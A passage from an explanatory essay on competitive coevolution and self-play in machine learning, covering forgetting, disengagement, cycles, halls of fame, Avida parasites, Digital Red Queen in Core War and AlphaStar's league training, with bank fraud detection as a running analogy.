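### Forgetting, and the case for staying simple

Watson and Pollack also tried a game in which each player has ten numbers, and the number on which two players differ most decides the winner. Noble reports that players specialised in a few numbers at a time and no true generalists evolved. A player that is far ahead on one number gains nothing from raising the other nine, so those can fall without affecting its results.

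Benford and Lehre (2025), in *Why Playing Against Diverse and Challenging Opponents Speeds Up Coevolution*, describe a related failure they call forgetting. If a learner needs a skill against only one type of opponent, it may lose that skill when that type disappears from the population. A fraud screen could similarly forget how to catch card testing if nobody attempted it for years.

Bucci and Pollack's *Focusing versus Intransitivity* found that over-specialisation in a game with no loops (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) could cause more trouble than loops do. For a narrow service such as a fraud screen, over-specialisation matters more than loops, because the screen can keep getting better at the fraud it sees while the range of fraud it can catch shrinks.

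Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano reported a similar lack of general skill in robots in *Coevolving Predator and Prey Robots* (1998). They evolved neural networks to control two small wheeled robots, one chasing the other. The predator had a camera, and the prey could move twice as fast. Chasing and escaping improved at first, but then the robots kept rediscovering the same kinds of strategy. Nolfi and Floreano argued that in some circumstances a simple strategy that evolution can quickly adapt to the current opponent is better than a complex one that works against many.

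If a learner can switch quickly from one specialized skill to another, there is little pressure to have both at once. This is a reason to expect specialists even where generalism has no direct disadvantage. For example, a bank that can retrain its fraud model overnight has less need for a broad model than a bank that takes six months.

### When one side is too far ahead

Disengagement happens when one side gets so far ahead that neither side has a signal to follow, whereas learners that go in circles still have one. In the simplest number game, each player is a number from 0 to 100 and the higher number wins. Suppose one population has numbers between 60 and 70, and its opponents have numbers between 10 and 40. The first population wins every match, so selection can't favour a 40 over a 10 in the losing population, or a 70 over a 60 in the winning one.

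In Watson and Pollack's simulations, as Noble describes them, two populations of 25 played this game. When each player's fitness came from matches against 15 opponents, both populations reached the maximum. When it came from a single match, they repeatedly disengaged. The garter snakes that could eat every newt they caught had disengaged in much the same way.

The loss of signal is gradual in games of chance or skill, and the Elo rating system used in chess shows roughly how large it is. Under Elo, the probability of winning depends only on the difference in ratings, and a player 400 points ahead scores about ten wins for each loss. For that player, a small improvement changes the probability of winning by a third as much as it would against an equal opponent. That fraction falls to 4% at 800 points ahead and 0.04% at 1,600. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Open-ended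 Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that self-play avoids this problem because the opponent improves along with the learner.

When two different populations compete, designers have to keep the sides matched. Disengagement is more likely when the task is easier for one side. One remedy is to reward parasites for telling good hosts from bad ones instead of for beating as many as possible, much as a teacher sets an exam that some pupils will pass and others fail. *Caring versus Sharing* reports that this prevented disengagement in a simple matching game by preserving differences between the players' scores.

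Training against a wide variety of weak opponents doesn't work as well as having learners compete against one another. Benford and Lehre proved this for a game in which players face a series of challenges. At each challenge, one player picks one of two positions and the other must give the right answer for it, and whoever makes the last mistake loses. If an evolutionary algorithm tests its players only against random opponents, the number of games it needs grows exponentially with the number of challenges. Random opponents make so many late mistakes that a correct early answer almost never decides the game. If the players compete against one another and the algorithm is suitable, the number of games grows only a little faster than the square of the number of challenges.

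### Mediocre stable states

Two learners can also get stuck while both are receiving clear feedback. Suppose two self-taught tennis players practise only with each other and always stay at the back of the court. When one takes a hesitant step towards the net, the other easily hits the ball past them, so both learn to stay back. A player who had properly learned to attack the net might beat either of them, but neither will find out, because every small step towards playing that way loses points.

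Sevan Ficici and Jordan Pollack wrote in 1998 that learning through self-play often ends in a mediocre stable state, where neither player gains from any change it tries. This can look like a Nash equilibrium, where neither player could gain from a change of any size. A researcher can expose the difference by training a new attacker from scratch against the settled player. If the attacker starts winning, the players had not reached the equilibrium.

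*Caring versus Sharing* found that holding parasites back also made co-evolution less likely to stop in a mediocre state. A bank could test whether its contest with fraudsters had settled well by hiring people to attack it with methods that its usual fraudsters don't use.

### Strength and cycles in the same game

Most games involve both skill and rock-paper-scissors cycles. Balduzzi and colleagues showed how to separate the two in any symmetric zero-sum game, where both players have the same options. They describe a game by a function φ(v, w), the advantage of player v over player w, such as v's probability of winning minus one half. Because one player's advantage is the other's disadvantage, φ(v, w) = −φ(w, v).

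They call a game transitive if every player has a rating f and player v's advantage over player w is the difference in their ratings, φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w). They call it cyclic if each player's advantage, averaged over all opponents, is zero, so that wins against some opponents are always offset by equal losses against others. They prove that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic game.

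With a finite group of players the calculation is easy. A player's rating is their average advantage over everyone in the group, counting themselves as zero. Suppose that A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time, and A beats C only 70% of the time. The ratings are then 0.2 for A, 0 for B and −0.2 for C:

| Pair | Advantage | Difference in ratings | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | +0.4 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
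| B against C | +0.4 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| C against A | −0.2 | −0.4 | +0.2 |

The remainder is rock-paper-scissors: A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all by the same margin. This cycle can't be seen from who beats whom in the full results, where A is plainly the best and C the worst. *Principal Trade-off Analysis* (2022) describes the same split for any table of pairwise results.

In a purely transitive game, it doesn't matter whom a learner trains against, because the same changes help against everybody. But if the probability of winning levels off as ratings diverge, as in Elo, the learner needs opponents near its own level, which self-play supplies. Self-play relies on the assumption that a version that beats its predecessor will also beat all earlier versions, which fails in the cyclic part of a game. *A-PSRO* (2023) notes that learners that take small steps in the most promising direction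 often stagnate in the cyclic part of real games.

The split depends on which players are in the table. If the table contains only rock and paper, paper looks simply better, and the cycle shows up only when scissors is added. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that any strategy that seems inferior could be part of a cycle that nobody has seen in full. Similarly, a bank that retires a detector for an old kind of fraud may lose the one that would catch a scheme that hasn't appeared yet.

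### The spinning top

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the games people enjoy playing combine transitive strength and cycles in the shape of a spinning top. Height represents transitive strength, and width represents how many strategies of about the same strength beat one another in cycles. A few excellent strategies are at the top. Only a few are at the bottom, because losing to almost everything takes some effort. The wide middle contains many mediocre strategies, each with its own strengths and weaknesses.

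Czarnecki and colleagues proved only that the middle contains enormous cycles. Their proof uses strategies that communicate through their moves. In Go, a player could place stones on one half of the board in an order that encodes an identity number, and read the opponent's number from the other half. Both players then look up the pair of numbers in a table fixed beforehand and play to the result listed there. If each player can send n bits before the result is decided, the game can contain up to 2ⁿ strategies with any pattern of wins, draws and losses among them, including one giant cycle. This allows 47 such strategies in noughts and crosses and at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ in Go, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

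No sensible player would use these strategies, because they deliberately lose half the time. The proof therefore shows that cycles exist, but not that learners will encounter them. It also doesn't show that games narrow towards the top, which Czarnecki and colleagues tested by experiment.

The experiment covered nine games: noughts and crosses, a version of it in which making a line loses, Connect Four, Hex on a 3×3 board, Go and Quoridor on 3×3 and 4×4 boards, and StarCraft II. For each of the eight board games, the researchers built about 1,000 players from standard search programs, varying how far ahead each program looked and its random choices, and including some that tried to lose. They then played them against each other and sorted them into groups called Nash clusters. The first cluster contains every player that appears in the Nash equilibrium of the whole population. Removing those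 players and solving the game again gives the next cluster, and this repeats until no players remain. A large cluster means that many different strategies are needed at that level.

All nine games showed the spinning-top shape. This is encouraging evidence, but the boards were tiny, and 1,000 players are a very small sample of the strategy space, since even noughts and crosses has more than 10⁵⁶⁷ strategies. The researchers also included the deliberate losers to make sure they found the narrow bottom. The StarCraft players all came from training one system, AlphaStar, and Czarnecki and colleagues say the StarCraft results describe that system more than the game.

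### How large a population needs to be

The shape affects how many opponents a learner needs. In an idealised game made of layers, every strategy beats all those in the layers below, and all cycles stay within a layer. A learner holding only rock will accept paper, then scissors, then rock again, and never leave its layer. If it holds all three and accepts only a newcomer that beats them all, the newcomer has to come from a higher layer. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that a population that has passed the widest layer will eventually reach the top if it is at least as large as the layer it occupies. Before that point, it needs to be as large as the widest layer.

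Real games aren't layered so neatly, so they also ran a learning test on the nine games. They started with a population of the weakest players and repeatedly replaced the oldest with the weakest available player that beat the population on average. Small populations went in circles. Above a critical size, which varied from game to game, learning almost always reached the strongest strategy. A developer can't calculate that size without working through the whole game. But a program that starts out stronger, because it has learned from human games or can search ahead, has fewer styles to cover.

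Games designed by theorists behaved differently. In a game with Elo ratings and no cycles, a population of one was enough. In the disc game, where each player is a point in a disc and beats every point in the half-turn anticlockwise from it, no population was large enough. In Blotto, two players secretly divide a fixed number of units among several fields, and each wins the fields where they have more. The clusters in Blotto kept growing as play improved, because an opponent can exploit a player who favours any one arrangement.

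Spreading a limited number of fraud checks over cards, transfers and new accounts looks more like Blotto than Go. The contest between a bank and its fraudsters is also asymmetric, so none of these results applies to it directly. The bank can't assume it will face fewer kinds of attack as both sides get better.

### A billion games of human chess

All the players in the board-game tests were programs, which may make different mistakes from people. Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, repeated the analysis with over a billion games between people on the chess websites Lichess and the Free Internet Chess Server. They divided players into narrow rating bands, treated each band as one strategy, and tabulated the average results of each band against every other, counting games played as both White and Black.

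Sanjaya and colleagues found the spinning-top shape in every year from 2013 to 2020. Nash clusters were largest, and three-way cycles most numerous, between ratings of about 1300 and 1700. When they ran the same kind of learning test as Czarnecki and colleagues, learning converged as long as the starting population had 50 or more bands, because the clusters were never much larger than 50.

They also noticed that most players have ratings between 1300 and 1700, where people complain of getting stuck. They suggest that players there have to learn to counter many different styles before they can move up. That is plausible, but most players would be in the middle even if cycles played no part, as with many human abilities.

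Each rating band averages the results of thousands of players, so a cycle between bands isn't a cycle between playing styles. If players rated 1500 score slightly better than expected against players rated 1510, this may be chance. The method may also have produced some of the narrowing at the top and bottom. Where players from two bands had never met, Sanjaya and colleagues filled in the result that Elo ratings predict, and Elo predictions can't contain cycles. Such gaps are probably most common among very strong and very weak players, of whom there are few. The figure of 50 is a count of rating bands, so the number of distinct styles a chess program would have to train against could be much larger or smaller.

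## What changes when past opponents are remembered

A learner that needs varied opponents can easily get them by keeping those it has already met, and this changes which new strategies succeed. In Watson and Pollack's game of number pairs, two pairs are compared only in the position where their numbers are closest, and the higher number wins. (1,6) replaced (4,5) and (2,4) then replaced (1,6), so the population ended up with lower numbers in both positions. If a newcomer has to beat every earlier champion as well as the latest one, (2,4) can't take over, because it beats (1,6) but loses to (4,5). A pair such as (5,7), which beats both, still can.

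A record of old opponents doesn't guarantee that each newcomer is better. The weak player (5,1) also beats both champions, because it is closest to each of them on the first number, where it is higher. Adding more opponents to the record rules out more newcomers that win without being better, while a player who is higher than all the recorded opponents on both numbers always gets in. Rock-paper-scissors has no new strategies to find, so the same kind of record leads only to an even mixture, as fictitious play did.

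### The hall of fame

Rosin and Belew turned this idea into a training method in *New Methods for Competitive Coevolution* (1997) and tested it on three-dimensional noughts and crosses and on Nim, a game of taking counters from piles. They called the players being evaluated "hosts" and their opponents "parasites". The program stores the best parasite from each generation in a "hall of fame", and hosts play against the stored parasites as well as the current ones. A host that can no longer beat an old parasite loses points, even if no current parasite plays that way.

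Rosin and Belew also proposed a way to protect rare skills within a single generation. Each parasite carries a fixed prize, split equally among the hosts that beat it (Casas, 2015, *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing*). If 20 hosts beat the same parasite, each gets a twentieth of its prize, but a host that is the only one to beat a parasite gets the whole prize. A host with one unusual skill can therefore survive even if it is otherwise mediocre, so the population is less likely to lose that skill.

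Nolfi and Floreano found that their predator and prey robots kept rediscovering the same strategies. According to Casas, they accepted that keeping ancestors in a hall of fame reduces this cycling, but argued that it puts the learner under increasing pressure to beat past opponents and decreasing pressure to beat current ones. If a program stores one parasite per generation and draws opponents from the store at random, then by generation 1,000 the learner faces the newest parasite in only one game in a thousand.

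A later experiment suggests that predator and prey robots don't have to keep cycling through the same strategies. *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (2019) describes populations of 80 predators and 80 prey that evolved for 150,000 generations under what it calls a generalist algorithm. Every 10,000 generations, the researchers tested the robots against opponents from earlier and later generations. The robots improved against both, and later robots generally did better against opponents from their future than earlier robots had. Each side's average success still stayed fairly level, because the two sides' gains offset each other.

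### Parasites that keep their old abilities

Memory of old opponents can also persist in a population without a hall of fame. Zaman, Meyer and colleagues showed this in *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (2014), using Avida, where the organisms are small programs that copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for processor time.

A host in their experiment obtains the resource it needs by performing any of nine logic functions on binary numbers. A function's difficulty is the smallest number of NAND operations it requires. NAND, which gives 0 only when both inputs are 1, is the only logic operation built into the organisms' instruction set. NOT requires one NAND operation. EQU, which checks whether two bits are equal, requires five, and the shortest program that performs it needs nearly 20 instructions. A host gets the same amount of the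 resource for each function, so performing a harder one brings no extra direct benefit.

A parasite can infect a host only if they share at least one function, and it then takes 80% of the host's processor time. All 100 runs started with a host that could perform only NOT. The researchers added 400 parasites, which could also perform only NOT, to each of 50 runs. Each run lasted about 8,000 host generations at the ancestor's speed.

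EQU evolved in 17 of the 50 host populations that had parasites and in none of the 50 that didn't. The difficulty of the functions hosts performed also rose much faster and further with parasites. In an earlier Avida study without parasites, EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations, but the experimenters rewarded organisms more for harder functions. The parasites therefore had much of the effect of a hand-made reward scheme.

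Ordinary escalation can't explain this, because a harder function isn't in itself a stronger defence. A parasite that performs EQU infects every host that performs EQU, while one that performs only NOT infects none of them. Suppose parasites exploit hosts that perform NOT. Hosts that switch to NAND escape until the parasites evolve to perform NAND. If the parasites lose NOT, hosts can escape by returning to it, and the two sides can alternate between the two easiest functions forever. If the parasites keep NOT, the hosts need a third function, which must be harder because only NOT and NAND require a single operation.

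The parasites kept their old functions, often performing four or five, while most hosts performed just one. For each of the nine functions, Zaman and colleagues calculated the proportion of parasites that couldn't infect a host performing only that function. As hosts and parasites coevolved, the harder functions came to protect hosts from the most parasites.

The parasites benefited from keeping old functions because old types of host survived. In a typical population with parasites, the last common ancestor of the final hosts lived 3% of the way into the run, compared with 70% in a population without parasites. Rare hosts are safer from parasites, so several types coexist, and a parasite that can infect several types does better than one that can infect only the newest.

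### What the controls rule out

Zaman and colleagues ran several further experiments, each of which changed one part of the contest:

| What the hosts faced | Difficulty of the functions they evolved |
|---|---|
| No parasites | Lowest, with a slow upward drift |
| Parasites that co-evolved with them | Highest |
| One parasite at a time | No different from having no parasites |
| A fixed mixture of parasites from halfway through a co-evolution run | In between |
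| A recording of how the mixture changed during a co-evolution run | In between |
| Co-evolving parasites, removed halfway | In between |

In the one-at-a-time experiment, the researchers generated thousands of mutant hosts and picked one that resisted the parasite. They then picked a mutant parasite that could infect this host, and repeated the process for up to 50 rounds. Of 100 attempts, 56 completed all 50 rounds. Defence and counter-defence alternated as in a textbook arms race, but the functions became no harder than they did without parasites. A parasite only had to infect one host, so nothing rewarded it for keeping its old functions. The experiment therefore shows that adaptation and counter-adaptation are not enough by themselves to produce harder functions.

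The frozen mixture tests whether the hosts only needed a varied set of experienced parasites. Hosts evolved harder functions with it than without parasites, but not as hard as with co-evolving ones. The recording gave a similar result, so a varied set of parasites that changes over time isn't enough to match co-evolution either. In both cases the parasites couldn't respond to the particular hosts they faced. However, the hosts wiped out the parasites in 30 of the replayed runs, compared with 12 of the original runs, so part of the shortfall may reflect the time the hosts spent without parasites.

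A bank that retrains its fraud model on an archive of old fraud is in roughly the same position as the Avida hosts that faced recorded opponents. The Avida results suggest that such an archive is useful but puts less pressure on the model than live opponents would.

The difficulty of the functions fell substantially after the researchers removed the parasites, so the hosts needed continuing pressure to keep much of the gain. The gain also had a limit. When Zaman and colleagues started the hosts with EQU, the hardest function, the average difficulty fell at first because hosts could easily escape to simpler functions. Once the hosts had exhausted those, the average levelled off at about the same height as in the runs that started with NOT, well above the level of hosts without parasites.

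Hosts also became better at changing. The researchers took the most common host from each run and tested every possible single mutation of it. Mutations that switched a host from one function to another were more than ten times as common in hosts that had evolved with parasites as in those that had evolved without them. The difference was smaller but still clear between hosts that performed exactly the same functions, so harder functions didn't fully explain it. Selection had favoured lineages that could escape quickly, much as a fraud team under constant attack might learn to release new rules faster without making any single rule broader.

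### Why attackers broadened and defenders specialised

In Avida, parasites became generalists because each extra function let them infect more hosts. Hosts became specialists because they needed only one function to feed themselves, and each extra one gave parasites another way to infect them.

The gene-for-gene model gave the opposite result for defenders, because each extra detector let a host stop more parasites. So defenders will narrow if breadth means more points of entry, but if it means more ways of recognising an attack, they will broaden as far as the drawbacks of generalism allow.

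A bank has both kinds of defence, in its choice of products and in its fraud screen. Cards, instant transfers and cheques are all useful to customers, but each gives thieves another way in, so fraud is a reason to offer fewer of them. The fraud screen resembles a set of detectors, so thieves who keep their old tricks push it to catch more kinds of fraud. The specialist hosts in Avida are therefore a better guide to which products a bank should offer than to how its fraud screen will develop.

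The hosts' achievement was also narrower than the word "complexity" suggests. A host that performs EQU can resist parasites that earlier hosts couldn't, but this difficult skill is usually the only one it has.

### Digital Red Queen

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) deliberately kept old opponents in play and measured how this affected the range of opponents their programs could beat. The programs compete in Core War, a 1984 game in which programs called warriors fight inside a simulated computer. The computer's memory is a loop of 8,000 cells, and each warrior starts at a random place in it. Instructions and data share this memory, so a warrior can overwrite its opponent's code with an instruction that halts whatever runs it. Some warriors scatter such instructions through the memory, some copy themselves around it, and others search for the enemy before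 attacking. A warrior can run many threads, or parallel streams of instructions, and survives until all have stopped.

The Digital Red Queen algorithm repeats a simple loop:

1. Start with one warrior, w₀.
2. In round t, search for the warrior that scores best in a battle against all its predecessors, w₀ to wₜ₋₁, at once.
3. Keep the winner unchanged as wₜ and begin the next round.

The search in step 2 uses MAP-Elites, which sorts warriors into a grid by how many threads they start and how much of the memory they use. Each cell keeps only the highest-scoring warrior placed in it. The algorithm repeatedly picks a warrior from the grid, asks a language model (OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini) to modify it, and sorts the new version into the grid. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the grid with a single cell, the search produced weaker warriors, especially in later rounds. So remembering old opponents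 wasn't enough by itself, and the search also had to preserve variety.

The score rewards both surviving and eliminating others. In a battle of N warriors lasting T steps, warrior i scores

F(i) = (N/T) · Σ_τ [A_i(τ) / Σ_j A_j(τ)],

where A_i(τ) is 1 if warrior i is still alive at step τ and 0 if it isn't. At every step, the surviving warriors share N/T points equally. Suppose two warriors fight for 80,000 steps and one crashes after 20,000. Until then, each earns 1/80,000 of a point per step, or 0.25 in total. The survivor then earns 2/80,000 per step for the other 60,000 steps, which adds 1.5. The final score is 1.75 to 0.25, and if both had survived it would have been 1 each.

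Kumar and colleagues measured each warrior's generality, which they define as the share of 317 human-written warriors it defeated or tied in one-on-one matches.

In the first experiment, which had no history, the algorithm ran separately against each of 294 human-written warriors, for a single round each. Between them, the resulting programs defeated or tied 96.3% of the human-written warriors, but a single program defeated or tied only 27.9% on average. Like a bank's forty narrow fraud detectors, the programs covered a wide range only as a collection.

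Kumar and colleagues then ran the algorithm for many rounds from each of 96 different human warriors. They also varied the history length K, the number of most recent champions that a new warrior has to face. Average range rose over the rounds for every K. One of the best warriors defeated or tied 84.5% of the human warriors, though the researchers chose it as an example of strong performance.

History also reduced cycling, with 77% fewer three-way cycles across all runs at K = 10 than at K = 1.

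Warriors from independent runs also behaved more alike as the rounds went on, although their code did not become more similar. Kumar and colleagues measured behaviour by each warrior's scores against the human warriors, and code by a numerical summary from a language model. They compare the result to convergent evolution, in which unrelated species arrive at similar traits by different genetic routes.

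### How much of the gain comes from memory

Range rose even at K = 1, which complicates the case for memory. When warriors face only the latest champion, selection should do little to keep them good against older ones. One possible explanation is that Kumar and colleagues started each round's search with all the earlier champions, so old warriors could supply code for new ones even when they were no longer opponents. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that remembering opponents reduces cycling than that it widens range.

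The convergence between runs is weak. It appears only across many pooled runs, and the trend is logarithmic, so going from round 10 to round 100 would add roughly as much convergence as going from round 1 to round 10. Kumar and colleagues were surprised that different starting points led to similar behaviour, but the set-up may partly explain this. The runs used the same language model, instructions and grid, and differed mainly in their first warrior. As the rounds pass, that warrior becomes a smaller part of the opposition, or drops out if the history is short, so the runs face increasingly similar problems.

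Within each run, behaviour also changed less with each round. Part of this slowdown is built into the algorithm, as Kumar and colleagues acknowledge, because each new champion joins a larger set of opponents. The second warrior doubles the set, while the tenth enlarges it by only a ninth. Nolfi and Floreano made essentially the same objection to the hall of fame. Remembering every past opponent keeps the learner from returning to old strategies partly because the opposition barely changes between rounds, which also tends to make the learner settle.

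Testing against a fixed set of human warriors shows how many existing opponents a warrior can handle, but not how exploitable it is, which could still be very. Together, the 294 specialists defeated 89.1% of the human warriors, though none could beat a wide range of opponents alone, so effective attackers are not hard to find in this game.

All the gains are in Core War, where running many threads is a large part of what makes a warrior hard to kill. Sakana AI employs several of the researchers, and its summary, *Digital Red Queen*, suggests that the approach could help in cybersecurity, drug design and markets. The summary also describes the algorithm as a minimal version of earlier self-play methods and leaves to future work the more realistic case of many programs adapting at once. Earlier warriors in Digital Red Queen do not adapt to later ones, so they are closer to Avida's replayed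 parasites than to its live ones.

### Which opponents are worth keeping

If a growing record of past opponents slows learning, designers can give some of them more weight than others. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) does this in a simulated game of capture the flag between two teams of three boats. Its system, FAMOU, uses a language model to rewrite a team's whole control program and adds each new champion to the pool of opponents. When progress stalls, FAMOU doubles the weight of the current champion's hardest opponent and scales the others down. With four opponents weighted equally at 25%, the hardest would go to 50% and the rest to about 17% each.

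Li and colleagues compared FAMOU with two systems that kept a fixed pool of opponents. All three used the same language model. FAMOU's programs won 61.7% of games against opponents they had never met, compared with 34.2% and 31.2% for the other systems' programs. The stronger of the two rivals won 78.0% of games against the opponents it had trained on, compared with FAMOU's 74.3%, but did much worse against new ones. This is what we would expect if a fixed pool produces specialists. FAMOU's program also came first in a competition round with physical boats.

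However, FAMOU differed from its rivals in other ways and used more computing power for the same number of steps. When Li and colleagues removed only the growing pool of opponents, FAMOU's overall score fell from 0.521 to 0.450. This was a single run, and the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.084). Removing the longer test matches, in which candidates play 20 games against each opponent instead of three, reduced the score more, to 0.385. Scores from three games were almost unrelated to scores from longer tests. A system that picks its champions from such noisy scores will fill its memory with opponents that aren't especially good.

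In *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity*, Anne, Turati and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of choosing which of the previous generation's players the other side should train against. They tested them in Pong, a cat-and-mouse chase, and a chase with two pursuers and two evaders. One method chose players at random, and another chose players whose games looked different on screen. The other two began with a tournament against the previous set of opponents. One of these grouped players by which opponents they found easy or hard and kept the best from each group. The other treated each opponent as a separate goal and favoured players that no rival matched or beat on every goal, an idea Noble and Watson had tried in poker in 2001.

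Choosing opponents by tournament produced stronger players in all three games, though for some sides by only a point or two. The gain was clearest for the cats. The best cat from the grouping method won 56.7% of its chases against mice from all four methods, compared with 39.5% when opponents were chosen at random. The grouping method also produced a set of cats in which at least one could catch any given mouse, which neither random choice nor choice by appearance achieved. But in all three games, under every method, even the most robust player lost to at least one opponent.

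A learner's own past may also be too uniform to teach it much. Donaghy and Rastogi (2026), in *DEI*, ran the Digital Red Queen code with newer language models in three arrangements: one model alone, four copies of the same model that shared their champions after each round, and four different models that did the same. The total number of calls to the models was almost identical in each case. The table shows the highest share of a held-out set of human warriors that each model's champions defeated or tied:

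| Model | Alone | With three copies of itself | With three different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.5% | 82.5% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 75.0% | 72.5% | 76.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.0% | 70.0% | 76.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65.0% | 53.8% | 70.0% |

The mixed group did best for every model, but the researchers ran each arrangement only a few times, and most of the gaps are no larger than the variation between repeated runs. Sharing champions with copies of the same model was worse than working alone in two of four cases. Donaghy and Rastogi's figures for the combined quality and variety of the warriors also conflict. Their table puts the mixed group well ahead of the copies, but the caption of the matching graph puts the copies ahead.

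A clearer difference was in how often a champion from another group member was of a kind the receiving model didn't already have. This was true of 42% to 48% of champions from different models, but for three of the four models it was true of only 9% to 14% of champions from copies (for Sonnet the figure was 35%). A bank's archive probably has a similar gap, since it contains only the fraud people tried on that bank, and records from other banks would add schemes it hasn't yet encountered.

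## League training in StarCraft II

Few of a learner's past versions may expose its weaknesses, so a developer can train new opponents to do so. DeepMind did this with AlphaStar, a 2019 program that plays the computer game StarCraft II. AlphaStar is still the fullest worked example of a league, a growing collection of players that train against one another in different roles.

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, construct buildings and raise armies, and each sees only the parts of the map near their own units. Each plays one of three races, Protoss, Terran or Zerg, each with its own units and buildings. A game lasts about ten minutes, and DeepMind's agent AlphaStar chooses among roughly 10²⁶ possible actions at each step. Some types of unit beat one another in loops, so plain self-play can cycle through the same strategies. DeepMind's blog post *AlphaStar* (2019) reports that even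 fictitious play didn't produce strong agents.

### Three roles

Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe a league with twelve learners. Each race had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters. All of them started as neural networks trained to imitate human players. The system periodically added a frozen copy of a learner to the league as a new player that the others could train against.

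| Role | Opponents | When the system saves a copy | When the learner resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | Current main agents (35% of games), all past players (50%), and past main exploiters or old main agents it can no longer beat (15%) | Every 2 billion training steps | Never |
| Main exploiter | Current main agents, or their older copies while it is losing badly | When it beats all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After every copy |
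| League exploiter | All past players | When it beats every player in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | After one copy in four, on average |

At AlphaStar's speed, 2 billion steps took about eleven hours. A reset returns an exploiter to the network trained to imitate humans, so it loses everything it has learned in the league.

League training aims to produce strong main agents, and the exploiters exist to improve them. A main exploiter looks for a flaw in the current main agents, even if every other player in the league would beat it. A league exploiter looks for a strategy that no player in the league can counter. DeepMind compares exploiters to friends who help someone practise by exposing flaws in their game rather than trying to become good players themselves. The resets keep exploiters trying new approaches.

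### Choosing opponents

Fictitious play wastes many games on old players that the learner beats almost every time. Vinyals and colleagues replaced it with prioritised fictitious self-play, which picks opponents according to how the learner is doing against them. If x_B is the share of games the learner wins against player B, the probability of playing B next is

P(B) = f(x_B) / Σ_C f(x_C),

where the sum covers all the candidate opponents and f is a weighting function. The usual choice is f(x) = (1 − x)^p, which favours the hardest opponents, and favours them more strongly as p increases. Main exploiters, and main agents that are struggling, use f(x) = x(1 − x) instead, which favours opponents near the learner's own level.

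Suppose a learner has four possible opponents, and p = 2:

| Learner's win rate against the opponent | Equal chances | Hardest first, (1 − x)² | Own level first, x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% | 25% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 25% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 25% | 71% | 32% |

The hardest-first rule matters most when a dangerous opponent is rare. In a league of 100 old players, for example, the learner might win 90% of its games against 99 of them and only 10% against the last. If it picks opponents at random, it meets the last one in 1% of its games and can almost ignore it. Under the rule with p = 2, it meets that player in 45% of its games. The learner therefore has to be able to beat every opponent and can't rely on a high average win rate.

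AlphaStar's league partly answers Nolfi and Floreano's objection that a hall of fame crowds out current opponents. The learner spent almost no time on opponents it had mastered, and it played a fixed 35% of its games against current main agents, so it kept facing the newest opponents.

### How well it played

Each of the twelve learners trained for 44 days on 32 Google TPU chips, and the league grew to almost 900 players. The researchers limited AlphaStar to 22 actions every five seconds and made it view the map through a camera, as people do. They then had it play anonymously on Battle.net, the game's official online service.

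AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top division, with all three races and was rated above 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 ranked players on the European server. The networks that only imitated humans were rated above 84% of players, so the league accounts for the rest of the improvement.

### What each part contributed

Vinyals and colleagues also ran smaller experiments on one map, with Protoss against Protoss, to measure the effect of each part of the system. They rated the resulting main agents on an Elo scale where a bot that never acts has a rating of 0.

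A league of main agents alone reached 1540. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1824. A second measure, which compares whole leagues when each plays its best mixture of players, rose from 6% to 35% to 62% across the same three leagues. The exploiters made the main agents stronger and the league harder to exploit. However, 20 of the 57 test opponents were league exploiters from the full AlphaStar run, so part of the last gain may come from familiarity with that kind of player.

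The comparison of training methods shows that an agent can earn a high rating and still forget how to beat some of its past versions. Main agents trained only by plain self-play reached a rating of 1519, barely below the 1540 of those that split their games between self-play and prioritised fictitious self-play. But against the past versions they did worst against, the self-play agents won only 46% of games on average, compared with about 70% for agents trained by the other methods. Agents trained only by prioritised fictitious self-play forgot less but reached only 1273, and those trained by ordinary fictitious play reached 1143.

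Surprisingly, allowing AlphaStar more actions per minute made it weaker. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that the faster agents focused on controlling units more precisely instead of learning a variety of strategies. If so, competing on speed was easier and left less room for developing broader skills, and limiting the agents' speed helped them develop those skills.

### Variety from human games

Competition alone produced almost no progress. Suppose an agent has learned to fight well with ground units. If it tries building a few aircraft, it will use them badly and lose more often, so it learns to stop building them. It would have to carry out a precise sequence of actions over thousands of steps before aircraft helped it. The two tennis players who never learn to attack the net are stuck for the same reason.

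Vinyals and colleagues used 971,000 recorded human games to get around this. The agents started by imitating them. During league training, they paid a penalty whenever their choices strayed from those of the imitating network. The main agents also sometimes got a reward for following the opening of a randomly chosen human game, meaning the first 20 buildings and units its player made. The ratings show how much each use of the records added:

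| Training | Rating |
|---|---|
| League training with no human games | 149 |
| Imitation of human games only | 936 |
| League training that starts from imitation | 1020 |
| The same, with a penalty for straying from human play | 1400 |
| The same, with rewards for following human openings | 1540 |

An agent trained without human games rated lower than the easiest opponent built into StarCraft II, which scored 418. More surprisingly, league training raised the rating of agents first trained by imitation by only 84 points when they were free to drift away from human play. Nearly all the gain from league training depended on keeping the agents close to human play during that training. DeepMind explains that some strategies are easier to improve than others, so a learner without this constraint concentrates on those and gets worse at the rest until they look useless.

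Much of AlphaStar's range therefore came from strategies that people had already invented, which the league kept in use and made stronger. Because training needed a million human games to get started, it is also weak evidence that competition generates breadth by itself.

### Disposable specialists

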